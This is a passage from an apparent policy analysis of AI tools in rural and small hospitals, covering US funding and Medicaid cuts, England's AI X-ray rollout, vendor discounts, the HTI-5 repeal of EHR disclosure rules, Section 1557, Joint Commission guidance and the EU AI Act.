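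Many rural hospitals also have more urgent problems. HealthTech's *AI in Rural and Critical Access Healthcare* (2026) reports that half of rural hospitals run at a loss and that many have had to cut services such as maternity and cancer care. The law that created the fund also cut Medicaid, and KFF's *A Closer Look at the $50 Billion Rural Health Transformation Program* (2026) compares the two. KFF estimated in 2025 that the cuts would reduce rural Medicaid spending by $137 billion over ten years, nearly three times the size of the fund. States can't simply use the money to keep hospitals open, because CMS caps payments to providers for patient care at 15% of each award.

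Supporters reply that AI can bring in money. HealthTech reports that hospitals appeal fewer than 1% of denied insurance claims, although more than 80% of appeals succeed, and that software could prepare many more appeals. The success rate would probably fall if hospitals appealed more claims, since staff now choose the ones they expect to win. Laurence Coman of Avo, which sells AI tools to about 30 rural hospitals, told KGOU that one critical access hospital in Montana had no claims denied after it began using them. This is a seller's account of one customer, but if the savings are real, they could help pay for nurses, who may do more for patients than a risk score would.

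Federal control over the fund has mixed effects. CMS can withhold or recover money from states that break the terms of their awards, and the law limits their right to appeal. *Backed by Threat of Clawbacks, Feds Wield Tight Grip* (Tribble and Zionts, 2026) reports that federal officials decide where and how states spend the money. *The $50B rural health transformation fund is pushing many hospitals to shrink* (Brady, 2026) cites some experts who say that many states therefore prefer proven ways to save money, such as smaller inpatient services, to untested ideas. That caution may protect patients from poor AI tools. A hospital with fewer inpatients would also have less use for a sepsis score or a ward alert.

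Payments have also been unreliable. Tribble, Zionts and Sable-Smith (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Delays Awards Slated To Improve Rural America’s Health* that states still didn't know their second-year amounts a week after the first budget period ended on October 30, 2026. On November 20, Tribble (2026) reported in *Democrats Demand Answers From Oz After Delay in $50B Rural Health Awards* that 18 members of Congress had written to the head of CMS to complain about the delay and a lack of transparency. A hospital that depends on this money for an annual AI subscription can't safely sign the next contract.

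### England's plan for every trust by 2029

In June 2026 the government announced £20 million to extend AI chest X-ray software to all NHS trusts in England by 2029, according to Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026). Half of the trusts already had the software. A year earlier, about a third of acute trusts had working tools through the national fund, though the two counts may not cover the same trusts.

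If about 62 acute trusts still lack the software, £20 million comes to about £320,000 each, almost exactly the average grant in the first phase. Money was not the main obstacle in that phase, and installation may be even harder for the remaining trusts if those with the best equipment and most willing staff went first.

The English plan would give patients more equal access to the software than the American fund, which lets each state choose what to buy, but the evidence that the software improves their health is weaker. The government says radiologists now take an average of four days to analyse scans, compared with eight days for the most complex cases before. This comparison has no control group and may not involve similar cases. In the randomised English trial, using software to reorder the queue did not significantly shorten the time to a CT scan or a diagnosis. The software also doesn't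 add CT slots, so a trust with too few will still be short of them in 2029.

The government is also spending £8.1 million to test six other technologies at 12 trusts and one GP partnership in England and Scotland. The studies will measure effects on patients and productivity, and the government plans to expand the use of tools that prove effective. Testing before expansion is better for a trust with little money to spare, because the trust would learn whether a tool helps before having to install it.

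### Vendor discounts

Companies also offer discounts. HealthTech, a magazine published by the technology reseller CDW, reports that Microsoft offers eligible rural hospitals 60% off Dragon Copilot, its AI scribe. Price may well be the main barrier to adopting a scribe, because the software needs little local data. A discount is the quickest of these measures, since it needs no grant application.

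Microsoft gains customers who may find it hard to leave. When a 60% discount ends, the bill rises to two and a half times the discounted price. By then doctors may depend on the scribe, as they seem to at Central Montana. A hospital can reduce this risk by getting the renewal price in writing before it signs. The discount doesn't cover testing. No independent study has yet shown what happens to rural hospitals when such offers end.

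### The rules in December 2026

Funding can pay for a tool at a small hospital, but someone still has to check whether the tool works there. Several rules address this problem, and they differ in who must do the checking.

| Rule | Who has the main duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US disclosure rule for predictive tools in certified EHRs | EHR vendor | Ends on December 28 |
| US rule against discrimination by decision support tools | Hospital | In force |
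| Joint Commission guidance and certification | Hospital | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act's requirements for medical devices | Manufacturer, with some duties for the hospital | Main duties not yet in force |

### Disclosure by EHR vendors

Since January 2025, vendors of certified EHRs have had to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post, says these include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how the vendor will monitor it. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified EHRs. The requirement reached nearly every hospital, because more than 96% use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces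 New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

In October 2026 ONC, the federal health IT office formerly called ASTP/ONC, issued the HTI-5 rule, which abolishes the disclosure requirement entirely. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule also ends vendors' duty to manage their tools' risks. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review of the rule for Congress, confirms that it takes effect on December 28. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, notes that the final rule is milder than the December 2025 proposal. It removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of 34.

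ONC's main argument is that hardly anyone used the disclosures. In the proposal, it wrote that most clinicians lack the time or technical background for them, and that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. It also argued that the requirement burdened vendors and discouraged innovation. ONC expects the whole rule to save about $108 million a year, mostly in vendors' compliance costs, though it is unclear how much of that would reach hospitals through lower prices.

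Opponents say ONC focused on the wrong readers. Nonalgorithmic argues that the disclosures mattered most to the committees that decide whether a hospital buys a tool. California Department of Justice (2026) objected to the proposal on similar grounds. During its inquiry into bias in healthcare software, which began in 2022, many hospitals told the department that they relied on vendors' assurances that a tool was fair and had little insight into how it worked. The department also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of some 150 respondents rated transparency as important, which shows demand for the information but does not show that hospitals used it.

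The change may affect small hospitals more than large ones, because small hospitals with predictive AI rely more on their EHR vendor's models, which the rule covered. Disclosure also spares hospitals from repeating one another's work. If each of the 731 hospitals with version 2 of Epic's sepsis score spent 40 hours collecting the same facts, they would spend more than 29,000 hours in total, while Epic would have to write the facts down only once.

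Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 facts in their contracts. A large health system can probably insist on this, but an independent 25-bed hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. The Coalition for Health AI's voluntary version had reached 36 health systems, and the three named in the California letter are all large. Small hospitals could still benefit if vendors keep publishing the disclosures to satisfy their biggest customers.

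In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC predicts that lower barriers to certification will increase competition and give providers more choice. That would help small hospitals whose AI options depend on their EHR, but it is too early to see any such effect. The National Rural Health Association (NRHA) warned in its comment on the proposal that deregulation could widen the gap between urban systems and small rural hospitals if it assumes that all have similar technology.

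Patients are losing only limited protection. The rule required vendors to disclose their testing but did not require that the testing be good, so a vendor could comply by disclosing that it had no results from outside hospitals. The rule gave a small hospital better information for choosing a tool, but the hospital still had to find out how the tool performed on its own patients.

### Discrimination by decision support tools

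A separate federal rule, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, bars hospitals that receive federal health funding from discriminating through patient care decision support tools by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Since May 2025, these hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those that do. This requirement covers Epic's sepsis score, which uses age.

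The health department has said it will consider a hospital's size and resources when judging what is reasonable, so it would expect more of a large hospital with an IT department than of a small provider. That makes the rule easier for small hospitals to follow, but it may also leave their patients with less protection. Removing the disclosure requirement makes the rule harder to follow, since one of the 31 facts to be disclosed was whether a tool used characteristics such as race or age. ONC cited the discrimination rule as a reason the disclosures were unnecessary, but small hospitals may have relied on those disclosures to follow it.

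Checking a tool's inputs can also miss serious bias. The California letter describes a 2019 study in *Science* of software that chose patients for extra care. The software used past healthcare costs to measure how ill people were. Black patients had less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the software underestimated their needs. A search for tools that take race as an input would not have found this one. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but someone would have to compare outcomes between groups to notice the problem, and small hospitals rarely have enough cases to do so.

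The rule also doesn't treat living in a rural area or being poor as a protected characteristic. If a sepsis score misses more cases at a remote hospital because the laboratory closes at night, the hospital's patients have no claim under Section 1557 unless the harm falls on one of the protected groups.

### Joint Commission guidance and certification

The Joint Commission, a private organisation that accredits many US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. They ask hospitals to set up AI governance, protect data, tell patients about AI use when appropriate, check tools for bias, monitor their quality, report safety problems and train staff. They also announced plans for playbooks and a voluntary certification.

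These are sensible steps, and a written list could save a small hospital from inventing its own process. But the guidance leaves the work to the hospital without supplying an analyst to do it. Many critical access hospitals don't use the Joint Commission, because state inspectors can certify them for Medicare. If mainly large systems seek Joint Commission certification, it will show patients which hospitals have the staff to document their checks, and a small hospital with one well-chosen tool may have no certificate to show them.

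Rural hospitals have some influence on the Coalition for Health AI's work. Tom Vasko, who runs Newman Memorial, a critical access hospital in Shattuck, Oklahoma, sits on one of its advisory boards. His hospital has adopted Microsoft's AI scribe and a heart-monitoring programme with the Mayo Clinic. Vasko told KGOU that the scribe lets doctors see more patients, but that the hospital had not yet measured the tools' effects. Certification might encourage hospitals like his to measure them, but there is no evidence yet that certified hospitals use AI more safely than others.

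### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, places most of its duties on manufacturers. It treats AI as high-risk if it is, or is part of, a medical device that an outside assessor must approve. This includes most software that helps with diagnosis. The manufacturer must manage risks, keep technical records, design the tool so that people can oversee it, and use training and test data that suit the settings it is intended for. The data requirement addresses dataset shift, so a company that sells a sepsis score to small rural hospitals would have to consider whether data from large teaching hospitals are good enough. A scribe that only drafts notes is often not a medical device, so these requirements may not apply to it.

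The Act originally set August 2, 2027 as the date this protection would start for AI in medical devices. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to August 2, 2028. A separate proposal from December 2025 would take medical devices out of the Act's direct requirements and regulate their AI through medical device law instead. That law already requires manufacturers to have clinical evidence, but whether they would also have to match data to the place of use would depend on what legislators write into it.

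Hospitals must also follow the manufacturer's instructions, put competent staff in charge of oversight, monitor the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. If a hospital controls the tool's input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for the tool's purpose. A hospital where nurses enter readings hours late might struggle to meet that standard, and fixing the problem would take more staff.

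The Act could also discourage local adaptation. A hospital that substantially changes a high-risk tool in a way the manufacturer didn't plan for can become its legal provider and take on the manufacturer's duties. Changing a cut-off within the instructions shouldn't trigger those duties, but retraining a model might. A university hospital might accept them, while a small one would probably leave a poorly fitting model as it is. Manufacturers can avoid this problem by including local recalibration in the process they submit for approval.

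### Tying money to evidence

In *Artificial intelligence in rural health care*, a policy paper from the National Rural Health Association, Huang, Williams and Helle (2025) propose combining funding with rules. They want binding federal standards for AI devices because critical access hospitals have little capacity to evaluate tools themselves. They also want incentives for vendors to test their products on rural patients, and they would make public funding for AI depend on evidence that a tool works.

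A condition like this would keep public money away from untested tools. But hardly anyone has tested AI in rural hospitals, so a strict version would rule out nearly every tool, while well-resourced hospitals kept buying AI with their own money. Evidence from large hospitals would be easier to get, but it might not apply to rural ones. A fund could avoid both problems by first paying for a silent trial at a group of similar rural hospitals, then paying for wider use only if the results were good.
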